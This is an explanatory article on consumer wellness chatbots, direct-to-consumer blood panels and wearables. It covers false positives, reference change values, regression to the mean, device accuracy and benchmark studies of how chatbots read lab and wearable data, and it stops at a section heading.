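# Consumer wellness chatbots and unsupported personal health advice

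## What are wellness chatbots, and how do they produce personal advice?

A wellness chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company offers to the public for questions about health, fitness or lifestyle, and that no regulator has authorized as a medical device. Some are separate apps, and others are features of general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing one short fragment at a time. Developers then train the model further to answer questions.

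Older health websites showed every reader the same article, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in comparing the new products with WebMD. A chatbot with access to someone's blood tests, step counts and medical records gives each user a different answer. That can make the answer more useful, but the chatbot can also tell a person to do something that neither their data nor published research gives good reason to do, an error that general articles rarely make. An unsupported recommendation is personal health advice worded more strongly than the user's data and the published evidence allow.

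### The products in late 2026

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and gave it first to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), users could link US medical records, Apple Health (the store of health data on an iPhone) and apps such as MyFitnessPal and Weight Watchers. The feature was in a separate space within ChatGPT, but more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, often while they were planning a meal or a weekend. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company therefore released a revised version on 23 July 2026, which let the chatbot use connected data in any conversation, with the user's permission. This version was open to US adults on free and paid plans. Its name also changed from ChatGPT Health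 to Health in ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, by the market research firm EMARKETER.

Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on 11 January, days after OpenAI's first announcement. Much of that product is for hospitals and insurers, but paying subscribers to the Claude chatbot can connect lab results, health records and wearable data through Apple Health, its Android counterpart Health Connect, and the services HealthEx and Function. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) compares similar assistants from other large technology companies. Microsoft's Copilot Health, announced in March 2026, reads medical records and data from devices such as the Apple Watch, Fitbit and Oura, and helps users search for a doctor by location, insurance and language. Amazon's assistant, part of its One Medical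 clinics, can book appointments and arrange prescription renewals through Amazon Pharmacy. Verily Me, from a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, pairs an assistant named Violet with licensed clinicians who review users' records. Clinicians do not review ChatGPT's or Claude's answers as users receive them.

The wearable device makers Whoop, Oura and Google's Fitbit each put a conversational assistant in the app that displays the device's readings. The assistant can use the maker's own sleep or recovery scores, which an outside chatbot may not receive.

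Whoop and Oura have also begun to sell blood tests, entering a market that subscription companies built. These companies sell panels of biomarkers. A biomarker is a measurement that indicates some bodily state, such as resting heart rate or the level of ferritin, a protein that stores iron. Michigan Public's *You can order your own bloodwork now* reports that Function Health charges $365 a year for two rounds of testing that cover more than 160 biomarkers, Superpower advertises over 100 tests for $199, and Oura sells a smaller set for $99. Oura and Function pay outside clinicians to interpret the tests and to call customers whose results are critical, but most customers never hear from these clinicians and have nobody to ask about their results. Function has responded by linking its results to ChatGPT.

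On 15 November 2026 Apple released an app for its Apple Health AI Usage Study, which up to 200,000 US adults aged 21 and over may join. Apple says participants ask everyday health questions and receive answers with linked citations from OpenEvidence, an AI service that doctors use. They may also share measurements such as resting heart rate, sleep or lab results. The study is meant to find out what makes people trust such answers, how well they understand them and what they do afterwards. Apple is separately rebuilding the Health app that comes with the iPhone. Apple's *Redesigned Health app expands language support* describes a section of tailored recommendations and a "Health Age", a figure that compares the state of a user's body with their actual age. In early November that version was still in testing, with release due by the end of the year.

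### How many people use them

OpenAI reports the largest figures. In January 2026 it estimated, from its own analysis of de-identified conversations, that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gave the same figure in June, and by late July OpenAI's figure had risen to more than 300 million. These totals include people who ask about insurance and exercise habits as well as lab results. They do not measure how many people have connected their records or how many act on an answer.

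Survey data is more limited. ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 35% of adults, and about half of adults under 30, already use AI chatbots. The article is about health, but it does not limit the figure to health questions, so the share who ask about their health may be lower. The available figures for wearable and blood-test companies cover customers, many of whom may never open an assistant. Oura has sold about 5.5 million rings, and Function has hundreds of thousands of members.

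### From data to advice

Suppose a 40-year-old woman wears a smart ring at night and had a blood panel in the spring. She has connected the data from both to a chatbot, and she asks it why she has been tired and whether she should take anything. Her question goes through several stages before she gets an answer, and each stage can lose information or add information that wasn't in the original.

**Import.** The ring's sensor picks up small changes in light as blood moves through the finger. The maker's software turns this signal into a heart rate and then into estimates of sleep. If sharing is on, some of these figures pass to Apple Health and from there to the chatbot. OpenAI warns that the data transferred varies by app and metric, and that some proprietary scores may not transfer. The chatbot might therefore receive the woman's heart rate but not the "readiness" score she sees each morning.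 Medical records go out of date. A medicine may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, and OpenAI asks users to correct such entries themselves. A blood result usually arrives as a number with a unit and a range, but without the circumstances of the test, such as whether the woman had a heavy cold that week.

**Selection.** A language model works only from its context, the text that the surrounding software supplies for each answer. The context holds the question, earlier parts of the conversation, instructions from the company and any personal data the software has added. Years of nightly readings are too long to include in full, so the software has to select some or reduce them to averages. By default, ChatGPT asks the user's permission before using connected records, then draws on whatever counts as relevant. OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the system decides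 what is relevant, though that decision can greatly affect the answer. If the software includes a woman's blood panel but leaves out her medication list, the model will answer as if she takes no medicines, and she has no easy way to notice.

ChatGPT's "memories", short notes it keeps from past conversations, can enter by this route too, so a guess a user once made about her own health could reappear months later as if it were a fact. The January version also let users write standing instructions to avoid sensitive topics or frame answers differently, which gave them some control over what it left out.

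**Text generation.** The model now writes the answer piece by piece, choosing each fragment by how well it fits the text so far. When the context lacks a piece of information, a plausible invention often fits very well, so an answer may describe a trend across two blood tests when the user has had only one, or give a cause for the user's tiredness that nothing in the data supports. Researchers call these inventions hallucinations, and companies train their models to avoid them. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians had commented on its models' outputs over 600,000 times by January 2026, and that it scores models against criteria that physicians wrote. How often errors remain depends on the model and the task. They are hard to spot from the wording, because a sentence copied from a lab report and an invented one can sound equally certain.

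**Recommendation.** Up to this point the answer may only have described the woman's data. She also asked what to take, and recommending something requires knowing what happens to people who take it, which her records cannot show. The model has to get this knowledge from its training text or a search. Often the stakes are low. OpenAI's illustration shows ChatGPT suggesting a brisk 25-minute walk after dinner to a user who had missed a workout. But the same process produces suggestions about supplements, diets and further tests, in the same helpful tone. The terms of both ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare disclaim any use for diagnosis or treatment, as Epstein Becker Green notes, so users have to judge the advice themselves.

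Some answers lead to an offer of a product or service. The January version of ChatGPT could suggest connected apps when they seemed helpful, including Instacart, which turned a meal plan into a shopping list, and Peloton, which sells exercise classes. Amazon's assistant directs users to Amazon's own clinics and pharmacy. AppleInsider's *Apple Health & Quest team up for $119 blood panel* (2026) reports that Apple has arranged for users without recent lab results to order a panel from the laboratory company Quest through the Health app, without a doctor's order. OpenAI states that it does not use connected health data to target advertisements. Even so, an offer that comes straight after a personal finding seems more credible because of it, whether or not the product would help.

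### Three supports for personal advice

Personal advice of this kind is supported only if the measurement is sound, the result means something for the person receiving it, and the proposed action helps people like them.

A measurement is sound if another test would give roughly the same result. Most biomarkers vary from day to day even in perfectly healthy people, and every instrument adds some error, so a small difference between two readings may not reflect a real change.

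Interpreting a result is harder, because a laboratory's "high" or "low" flag conveys less information than most people assume. The laboratory compares each result with a reference interval, the range that contains the middle 95% of results in a reference group of healthy people, so one healthy person in twenty falls outside the interval on any given test. Whether a flagged result matters depends on the person's age, symptoms, medicines and other results.

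The claim that an action helps needs a different kind of evidence. The best evidence usually comes from a randomized trial, in which researchers assign people by chance to receive a treatment or go without it (often with a dummy pill instead). Random assignment makes the two groups alike in most other respects, so if one group does better, the treatment is the likely reason. In an observational study, researchers only record what people already do and what happens to them. People who take a supplement may also be richer, exercise more or see doctors more often, and any of these could explain why they are healthier.

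One invented but typical piece of advice fails on all three counts: "Your heart rate variability fell 12% last night, which points to low magnesium, so take a supplement before bed." Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, swings from night to night, so a single night's estimate from a ring cannot establish that anything has changed. Even a real fall would not point to magnesium, because a few drinks, a late meal or the start of a cold could produce the same reading, and the ring does not measure magnesium. If the user did turn out to be somewhat low in magnesium, the advice would still need support from trials in which people like her took the supplement and then felt or slept better.

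Michigan Public reports a case in which the advice held up. Lana McDonald, a 34-year-old teacher, bought Oura's blood tests and found eight results out of range, with no explanation. She searched online and ordered a ferritin test herself, which came back low. Two months later her doctor repeated the testing and got very similar results, so the measurement was sound. He diagnosed anemia and prescribed iron, a long-established treatment for low iron stores. Her cholesterol had also been flagged as "high", which did not worry the doctor given her age and health, though he suggested some changes in habits. The flagged results looked alike in the report, but only some of them justified medication.

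Connecting more data strengthens only two of the three supports. A longer run of readings makes the measurement more reliable, and a full medical history helps clarify what a result means for that person. Neither adds to what researchers know about whether a supplement works, so a chatbot with ten years of someone's records can still recommend a pill that no trial has shown to help.

The three supports also limit how confident the advice should sound. A chatbot is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely turn out to be true. When advice depends on several uncertain claims, the chance that all of them hold is lower than the chance that any particular one does. If each of the three supports has an independent 80% chance of holding, all three hold only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). Evidence that is far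 too weak to justify "you need iron" may still justify "you could ask your doctor about checking your iron".

Some advice hardly depends on personal data. An evening walk is good for most people who can manage one, and a missed workout recorded on the user's phone does little to change that. ABC News gives the example of someone who asks Apple's study app how to improve their resting heart rate and receives advice based on their own measurements instead of general recommendations. Those measurements are useful only if they change which action would help. Otherwise, the user has received general advice with their own numbers attached, and may trust it more than the same advice in a leaflet.

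## What can a blood panel or a wearable tell a healthy person?

A healthy person who buys a large blood panel should expect some abnormal results, because each test carries a one-in-twenty chance of a result outside the reference interval. If the tests are independent, meaning that one result gives no information about another, the chance that all n results are normal is 0.95^n, so the chance of at least one abnormal result is 1 − 0.95^n. That is 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. On a panel of 160 tests, a healthy person would have eight abnormal results on average.

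Doctors also risk more false positives when they order more tests. *A Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing*, a paper on the reuse of laboratory data, notes that researchers can correct their statistics for making many comparisons, but clinicians do not. Clinicians limit false positives by ordering each test to answer a particular question. Consumer testing companies run much the same long list of tests for everyone, so their customers lack that protection.

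Real tests are often correlated, which somewhat lowers the share of healthy people flagged at least once. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, simulated healthy people's results on two iron tests, ferritin and transferrin saturation (how much of the blood's iron-carrying protein is loaded with iron). Two independent tests would flag 9.75% of healthy people at least once. The simulated share was about 9.5% at a correlation of 0.3, 9.0% at 0.5 and 7.8% at 0.8. With a perfect correlation it would be 5%, because the second test would flag the same people as the first.

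Correlation makes flags cluster, so more people get none and a few get several at once, while the average stays at five per 100 tests. A cluster can be mistaken for confirmation of a problem when the results share one cause, as when a single hard workout may have raised three liver enzymes. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan suggest judging related results together, by how unusual the combination is among healthy people. Their method flagged about 5% of healthy people at every level of correlation. Laboratories still usually compare each result with its own interval.

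The 5% figure also holds only for people who resemble the reference group. Jeffrey Linder, chief of general internal medicine at Northwestern University's medical school, told Michigan Public that people's blood counts drift out of the normal range as they age, even when they aren't ill. Data from blood panels mostly come from patients. *Frequency of abnormal results in screening laboratory tests* describes 600 people who came to psychiatric emergency services, of whom 595 had at least one abnormal result. Only 97 received any treatment or further test because of one, so their doctors evidently thought most of the abnormal results needed no action. These patients were sicker than the typical customer of a wellness company, so the 99% rate does not apply to those customers.

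### How often a positive result is right

The positive predictive value of a test is the share of people with a positive result who have the condition. It depends on the test itself and on how common the condition is among the people tested.

Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test for it has 90% sensitivity (it detects 90% of those who have the disease) and 95% specificity (it clears 95% of those who don't). Among 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. Of the other 9,900, 5% also test positive, giving 495 false positives. Only 90 of the 585 positive results, or about 15%, are true. If a doctor gave the same test only to people whose symptoms put their risk at 10%, two-thirds of the positives would be true. A positive result is therefore less reliable when the test is sold to everyone. McCartney (2026), in *Commercial imaging screening tests*, quotes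 the World Health Organization's concern that companies promote packages of tests to people regardless of their age and risk factors.

When a condition is rare, even a very specific test can produce mostly false positives. *Direct-to-consumer tests* (Gram, Copp and colleagues) discusses a study in which over 6,000 people took a multi-cancer test, a blood test that looks for signs of many cancers at once. Fewer than 1% of them got a false positive, but so few had cancer that 57 of the 92 positive results (62%) were false. Finding out what the results meant took two to eight months of further investigation.

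Function Health sells a test of this kind as an extra. *The Function Index*, the company's summary of its members' results, reports that 6% of members with a colorectal cancer signal were under 45, the age at which US guidelines recommend starting screening. The company presents this as evidence that standard screening begins too late for some people, but it does not report how many of the signals turned out to be cancer.

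A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. Suppose the 585 people with positive results above take another test of the same accuracy. About 81 of the 90 with the disease would test positive again, along with about 25 of the 495 without it, so about 77% of the people who tested positive twice would have the disease. But if something in a person's blood caused a false result on the first test, it may do the same on the second, and repeating the test then adds little.

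### How large a change has to be

Someone who has blood tests twice a year will see nearly every result change. The reference change value is the smallest difference between two results that is unlikely to come from measurement error and normal fluctuation alone. Its formula, which *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* credits to Harris and Yasaka, can be derived in a few steps.

The formula combines instrument error, called analytical variation or CVa, with the body's normal fluctuation, called within-person variation or CVi. Both are standard deviations, written as percentages of the average. Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so a single result has a spread of √(CVa² + CVi²). A comparison involves two such results, which doubles the squared spread and so multiplies the spread by √2. About 95% of chance differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations. Therefore:

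Reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²)

If a test has an analytical variation (CVa) of 3% and a within-person variation (CVi) of 8%, the combined variation is √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5%, and the reference change value is about 24%. A fall from 100 to 80 is only 20%, so it could easily be chance.

Published values differ greatly between tests. This selection comes from *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*.

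| Test | Within-person variation (CVi) | Analytical variation (CVa) | Reference change value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Cholesterol | 6.0% | 2.0% | 17% |
| Glucose | 5.6% | 2.2% | 17% |
| Creatinine (kidney function) | 6.0% | 4.6% | 21% |
| Uric acid | 8.6% | 2.1% | 25% |
| ALT (a liver enzyme) | 19.4% | 5.6% | 56% |
| Total bilirubin | 21.8% | 2.2% | 61% |

An app that congratulates a user on a 15% fall in cholesterol may therefore be responding to random variation, and ALT can rise by 50% without clear evidence of a real change. The thresholds are also approximate. At a stricter 99% level, the laboratory in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* calculated a threshold of 19% for creatinine, while the data behind the table give 27%. *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* points out that the formula assumes the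 same within-person variation for everybody. It also recommends a version based on logarithms, which sets separate limits for rises and falls. In the example with 3% and 8%, the limits are a rise of about 27% and a fall of about 21%.

The more tests a person repeats, the more results will differ by chance. Function retests around 60 biomarkers mid-year, according to a comparison page by its competitor Superpower. Even if a member's health has not changed, about three of the 60 will differ from the earlier result by more than their reference change value.

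The same reasoning partly supports regular testing. For many biomarkers, healthy people differ from one another much more than each person varies over time, so the reference interval is wide compared with any individual's usual range. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian laboratory recommendations, warns that a small change can then matter even when both results are normal. Someone whose creatinine rises from the bottom of the interval to the top may have a kidney problem even though neither result would be flagged, and a record of earlier results would show the rise.

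### Why a low result often rises by itself

People tend to act on their most extreme results. These tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean.

Extreme readings tend to move back toward the average on a retest, and they move further when the test is less reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation between people's single readings that comes from lasting differences between them. The rest comes from measurement error and temporary fluctuation. Suppose a biomarker averages 100 in the population and has a reliability of 0.7. A person whose first reading is 60 should expect a retest of 100 + 0.7 × (60 − 100) = 72. Some people who score 60 are always about that low, but many others usually have a higher level and happened to take the test on a low day, so the average retest is above 60.

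People whose first reading is 60 would, on average, read 20% higher on a retest without any treatment. If readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, the reference interval starts at about 61, so a first reading of 60 is flagged as low. About 78% of people who started at 60 would be back in range on the retest.

If the company recommends a supplement to everyone with a low result and tests them again six months later, most customers' results will improve, and they will credit the pill. A chatbot that reads both results may do the same. Function's service could lead to this mistake, since it retests members and, according to Superpower, matches their results to recommended supplements. Some supplements do raise the level they target. To find out by how much, researchers need a comparison group that had equally low first readings and took a dummy pill, because regression to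 the mean will raise both groups' results alike. They would still need to test whether the higher level improves anyone's health.

A person can reduce the problem by repeating the test before starting treatment, as Lana McDonald's doctor did, and using the second result as the baseline. The reference change value cannot replace the repeat test, because its formula applies to two ordinary readings, and the first reading here drew attention for being unusually low.

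### Where "optimal ranges" come from

Some companies add an "optimal range", which is narrower than the reference interval and which they present as ideal. The choice of limits largely determines how many customers seem to have a problem. If each optimal range covered the middle half of healthy people, a healthy person who took 20 tests would fall outside the range on ten of them on average, compared with one for standard intervals.

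Function's own data show how much the choice of limit affects the number of people who fall outside it. Over 65% of its members were outside the optimal range for fasting insulin, and over half had high insulin with normal glucose. About 40% were above the optimal level for hs-CRP, a marker of inflammation, but only 14% had a level that Function describes as significantly raising the risk of heart disease. The company also reports that almost 25% of members were in the lower quartile for omega-3 fatty acids, but a quartile is a quarter of a group, so this suggests only that its members are about average.

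Function says insulin can rise years before standard tests show signs of diabetes. That may be true, and its members may be less healthy than the general public, since a third said they were already managing a chronic condition. But many people with normal glucose would also exceed the limit for "high" insulin if it were set too low. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow such people to see how many develop diabetes, then test whether acting on the insulin result prevents it.

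Most optimal ranges rest on associations, such as the one Function cites between high hs-CRP levels and heart disease. An association can identify people at risk without showing that a lower level would protect them. Gram and colleagues make the more basic objection that laboratories have no agreed reference intervals for judging the "wellness" of people without symptoms.

Cholesterol treatment targets have better support. The American College of Cardiology (ACC, 2026) and the American Heart Association recommend keeping LDL cholesterol below 100 mg/dL in people at borderline or intermediate risk of heart attack and stroke, below 70 in those at high risk, and below 55 in patients with heart disease at very high risk. In clinical trials, people whose LDL was lowered to such levels had fewer heart attacks and strokes. The goals also change with new trial results. The leaders of the guideline's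 writing committee already want a goal of 55 for more patients because of the VESALIUS-CV trial. An app that shows every user the same green band omits the differences in risk that help make these targets useful.

### How accurate wearable estimates are

Wearables measure some things well, such as resting heart rate. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* (Dial, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) compared five devices with an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical signal, in 13 healthy adults over 536 nights. The average error in resting heart rate was less than 2% for the two Oura rings and 2.7% for a Polar watch.

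Heart rate variability is harder to measure than heart rate. An ECG times the electrical signal of each beat, while an optical sensor times the arrival of the pulse at the finger or wrist. The intervals between beats vary by only a few hundredths of a second, so small timing errors that cancel out in an average heart rate can distort the variability reading. Casanova-Lizón, Sarabia and colleagues (2026), in *Pulse vs. R-R Interval*, tested a Garmin sensor and found nearly perfect agreement with the ECG for resting heart rate. For variability, the sensor gave similar values when they repeated a reading in the same session, but those values often differed widely from the ECG's, and the typical error changed with the size of the reading.

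A stable error matters less to someone who only follows their own trend on a single device than to someone who compares themselves with a population average or changes brands. Replying to Dial and colleagues, Grosicki and Presby (2025) argued in *Accurate comparison of wearables requires contextual equivalence* that fair comparisons require equivalent conditions. Both work for Whoop, whose heart rate readings had shown only moderate agreement with the ECG, so they have an obvious commercial interest. But their point also matters to users, because two devices that average different parts of the night can give different figures even when both sensors work correctly.

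Estimates of VO2 max are even less direct. VO2 max, or aerobic capacity, is the most oxygen a person can use during hard exercise, expressed in milliliters per kilogram of body weight per minute. Laboratories measure it by analyzing the breath of someone exercising to their limit. A watch typically estimates it from heart rate and speed during ordinary workouts, without measuring oxygen use.

*Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10* (a test of 35 people) found that the watch underestimated VO2 max by 6.25 units on average. The limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of individual errors, ran from 18.2 units too low to 5.7 too high. A person whose watch shows 45 could therefore have a true value from about 39 to 63. The watch placed five people in the correct fitness band for their age and sex, and 18 people at least two bands off.

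Google's Pixel Watch 3 was more accurate on average but still imprecise for individuals. *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* reports an average error of only half a unit, because high and low readings nearly cancelled out. Individual errors ranged from about 12.6 units too low to 11.5 too high, and only 30% of participants were placed in the right band. Accuracy can also depend on the wearer. *Validity of V̇O2max estimates from the forerunner 245 smartwatch* reports that a Garmin watch's estimates after two runs were off by an average of 2.8% for moderately trained athletes and 9.4% for highly trained ones. So a chatbot that tells someone their fitness is "poor for your age" based on a watch reading may well be wrong, though a steady rise over months of training could still be informative.

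### What follows an abnormal result

The main worry about consumer testing is what people do after they get their results. *Wellness testing in blood donation* gives an invented example. A 45-year-old blood donor receives a wellness panel showing raised liver enzymes, with an automated instruction to see her doctor, but she doesn't have one. The blood center refers her to the testing company, which tells her to consult a healthcare provider. After three weeks and two emergency department visits, a retest is normal, and recent exercise probably caused the first result.

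Doctors call a chain of follow-up tests a cascade. Linder told Michigan Public that a slightly abnormal blood count could lead to a bone marrow biopsy, which is painful and has a tiny chance of finding anything useful. Michigan Public also cites a study of cascades in medical care in which the first test was judged inappropriate in 33% of cases. This figure implies that most cascades begin with a reasonable test. The study did not cover consumer panels, and how often they cause cascades remains uncertain. Gram and colleagues cite interviews in which some users of consumer tests kept testing for reassurance, while others received abnormal results and never saw a doctor.

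Home tests often give buyers little guidance on who should take them or what to do after the result. *Direct to consumer self tests sold in the UK in 2023* examined 30 home tests from shops near the University of Birmingham. Only eight boxes stated who should take the test and when, and seven explained what to do after the result. In November 2026, researchers described easy access to dubious health tests as a "patient safety issue", according to Euronews' *Consumer screening tests make baseless health claims, UK study finds* (2026).

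Testing can cause harm even when the result is correct, because it can detect a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. This is called overdiagnosis, and the best evidence for it comes from cancer screening. In a European trial of prostate cancer screening, men invited for testing had fewer deaths from the disease over 23 years, but doctors also diagnosed 27 extra cases for every 1,000 men invited. Some of these men will have had treatment, with its side effects, for a cancer that would never have caused symptoms.

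Evidence on anxiety is more reassuring than critics often suggest. *Context-aware monitoring* (Shaywitz, Price and Sodickson, 2026) reviews studies of people who received genetic results or took a multi-cancer test. Seven genetic studies taken together found no significant rise in anxiety or depression. Distress rose briefly after the multi-cancer results but was low overall. However, Shaywitz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how repeated testing affects healthy adults. People who choose to join a study and receive results from its staff may also react differently from people who read their results alone in an app.

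In *Why Most Australians Consider It Valuable to Find Harmless Abnormalities*, Rozbroj, Hoo and colleagues (2026) found that most Australian adults they surveyed saw value in finding even harmless abnormalities. Warnings about false alarms may therefore put off fewer customers than doctors expect.

### The case for consumer testing

The providers' strongest example is lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle that raises the risk of heart attack and stroke. Lp(a) levels are mostly inherited, and about one person in five has a high level. The ACC guideline recommends that every adult have it measured at least once, and Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* lists this as a class 1 recommendation, the strongest kind. *Lipoprotein(a) Testing Trends in the United States 2015-2024* (Ramsis, Naguib and colleagues, 2025) found that only 0.24% of patients in a very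 large set of US medical records had the test in 2024. In *Clinician awareness, testing, and treatment for lipoprotein(a)* (Wong, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 2,002 US clinicians, 81% called Lp(a) a significant driver of heart disease risk, but only 41% agreed with testing everyone.

Function reports high Lp(a) in 23% of its members, close to the expected one in five. Many of those members probably would not have learned of it without the consumer panel. A high result can justify stricter control of other risks, such as LDL cholesterol. This supports testing Lp(a), but it lends little support to a subscription with 160 biomarkers. The ACC notes that people generally don't need to repeat the Lp(a) test, because lifestyle changes hardly affect the level. Apolipoprotein B, which Function found to be high in 54% of members, has weaker backing as a general test. For adults who do not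 take cholesterol-lowering drugs, the guideline says only that measuring it "may be reasonable".

A broader argument for frequent testing is that it could detect disease early with fewer false alarms, because each new result could be compared with the person's earlier ones. Shaywitz and colleagues, whose affiliations include Function Health and the supplement company Thorne, make the most careful version of this case. They cite two trials of lung cancer scans. In one, false positives fell from 26.3% in the first round to 15.9% by the third, and in the other, they fell from 19.8% to 3.9% over five and a half years. They also describe an AI model for prostate cancer developed on the records of nearly 30,000 patients. With sensitivity held at about 90%, the model's specificity rose from under 30% to over 90% as it received more past scans and clinical data.

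These gains are impressive, but they come mainly from scans and from patients under specialist care. Repeating a blood test may add much less. Measuring how fast PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, rises added little to a single reading, although doctors had hoped it would help. Shaywitz and colleagues explain that the trend came from the same measurement and so carried little new information. They also report that in a large trial in Britain's National Health Service, the Galleri multi-cancer test did not significantly reduce late-stage cancers after three years. They call the clinical validation of their own proposal "incomplete".

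Eric Topol, a cardiologist who favors collecting more health data, is harsher about the companies. He wrote in *The Business of Promoting Longevity and Healthspan* (2025) that they had provided no evidence of benefit and that they test indiscriminately, without first identifying who is at high risk. He does agree that trends within the normal range can be informative. The companies disagree about how much to test. Ricky Bloomfield, Oura's chief medical officer, told Michigan Public that the company had chosen a small set of tests over "scattershot" ones with little evidence behind them, and that most members would probably test once a year. Linder recommends less testing than that for healthy people, such as a cholesterol test every five years and one-time tests for HIV and hepatitis C.

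Consumer tests give people easier access to testing, which is a benefit even if the panels are too large. Gram and colleagues found that people turn to these tests when a doctor's appointment costs too much, is too far away or takes weeks to get, and that some use the results to persuade a doctor who had dismissed them. Private testing for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections may reach people who would otherwise go untested, and a positive result is more likely to be correct where infection is common. Function told Michigan Public that 40% of its members live in ZIP codes with median household incomes below $95,000, but that threshold is above the national median, so the figure gives little information about poorer patients.

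Oura's panel led to McDonald's diagnosis of anemia, though she had no symptoms of it and her doctor had never ordered blood tests for her. She still would not recommend the panel to people with health insurance, who she said could get the same test for free.

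## How accurately do chatbots read lab and wearable data?

Leading chatbots interpret lab results well when given a complete written case. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave 100 textbook cases to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 through their public websites. Each case described a patient's history, examination and first test results, then asked open questions about them. Two specialists scored the answers without knowing which model had written them. ChatGPT's main diagnosis fully agreed with the reference answer in 88 cases, Gemini's in 84 and DeepSeek's in 82.

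The specialists also rated each answer from 1 to 6 on diagnosis, interpretation, management and safety. ChatGPT averaged 22.5 out of 24, Gemini 21.1 and DeepSeek 20.6. All three averaged lowest on management, which covers the choice of further tests and treatment. ChatGPT gave advice that was clearly unsafe or contradicted guidelines in two cases, Gemini in four and DeepSeek in five. The specialists flagged only obvious errors, so an answer could recommend unnecessary tests without being flagged. For a healthy customer, unnecessary tests are a more likely problem than a dangerous treatment.

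The textbook describes patients whom junior doctors see in emergency departments, clinics and general practice, so the scores don't measure how a chatbot would advise someone who feels well but has eight flagged results on a panel of 160 tests. Only 32 of the cases came from the textbook's section on blood chemistry, immunology and genetics. The book may also have been in the models' training data, and all three models now have successors.

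### Explaining, interpreting and recommending

A chatbot needs only general knowledge to explain what ferritin is. To judge whether low ferritin explains a woman's tiredness, it also needs her history and other test results. To advise her to take iron, it needs evidence about treatment as well. A chatbot can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so a single accuracy score can be misleading.

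Google researchers found that Gemini 2.0, an older model, was much better at answering exam questions than at checking whether there was enough wearable data for an analysis. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that it correctly answered 82% of more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical and coaching exams. When asked to plan analyses of people's wearable data, it scored 5% on whether its plans checked that there was enough data to answer the question.

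### When the reference interval is missing

People who paste a lab result into a chatbot often leave out the laboratory's reference interval, so the model has to supply one. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, tested how consistently GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o supply these intervals. They sent 726,000 requests, all about an imaginary 30-year-old man or woman of fixed height and weight. About 247,000 answers, covering 47 lab tests, were consistent enough in format and units to compare.

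The limits still varied widely. For a typical test, the standard deviation was 16% of the average for the upper limit and 27% for the lower limit. If a model's upper limit for a test averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 16, and its answers followed a bell curve, about a third of them would be below 84 or above 116. A result of 105 would then count as normal in some conversations and high in others.

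GPT-4o's upper limits varied about a quarter as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and newer models may well be more consistent. But the limits varied most for tests that laboratories have not standardized. No single interval is correct everywhere for those tests, so memorizing more intervals can't solve the problem, even for a better model. Meyer and colleagues recommend that chatbots refuse to interpret a result without the laboratory's own interval. Every request in their experiment left out that interval, so they couldn't measure how much supplying it would help.

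### Months of wearable data

Wearable data is difficult in a different way, because the record may contain thousands of numbers and no laboratory has flagged the unusual ones. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta, tested 14 models on 4,084 questions about 200 real wearable users. The models received up to 500 days of readings on 16 daily measures, such as sleep and resting heart rate, along with each user's age, sex and, where relevant, blood results. Each question had ten possible answers, so guessing would score 10%.

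Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 60.2% and GPT-5.4 51.2%. Smaller models that anyone can download did worse, and the weakest scored 19.6%. Some questions required a calculation from the readings, and others asked what a pattern might mean for health. Every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the health questions than on the calculations. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 63.5% on the health questions and 45.0% on the calculations.

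Models also sometimes relied on what is generally true of people instead of the user's own readings. Lee and colleagues asked models how strongly two measures moved together. GPT-5.4 was right 63% of the time for pairs with an obvious link, such as steps and active calories, but only 15% of the time for equally strong links that it could learn only from the data, such as resting heart rate and stress. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 94% on both kinds. A user who asks whether exercise helps their sleep may therefore be told what is true of most people as if it were a finding from their own data.

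The benchmark is easier than everyday use in one respect, because Lee and colleagues kept only strong, stable patterns and discarded users with ambiguous data. Real records are often ambiguous, and when they are, a chatbot should tell the user that the data show no clear pattern.

### Running code on the data

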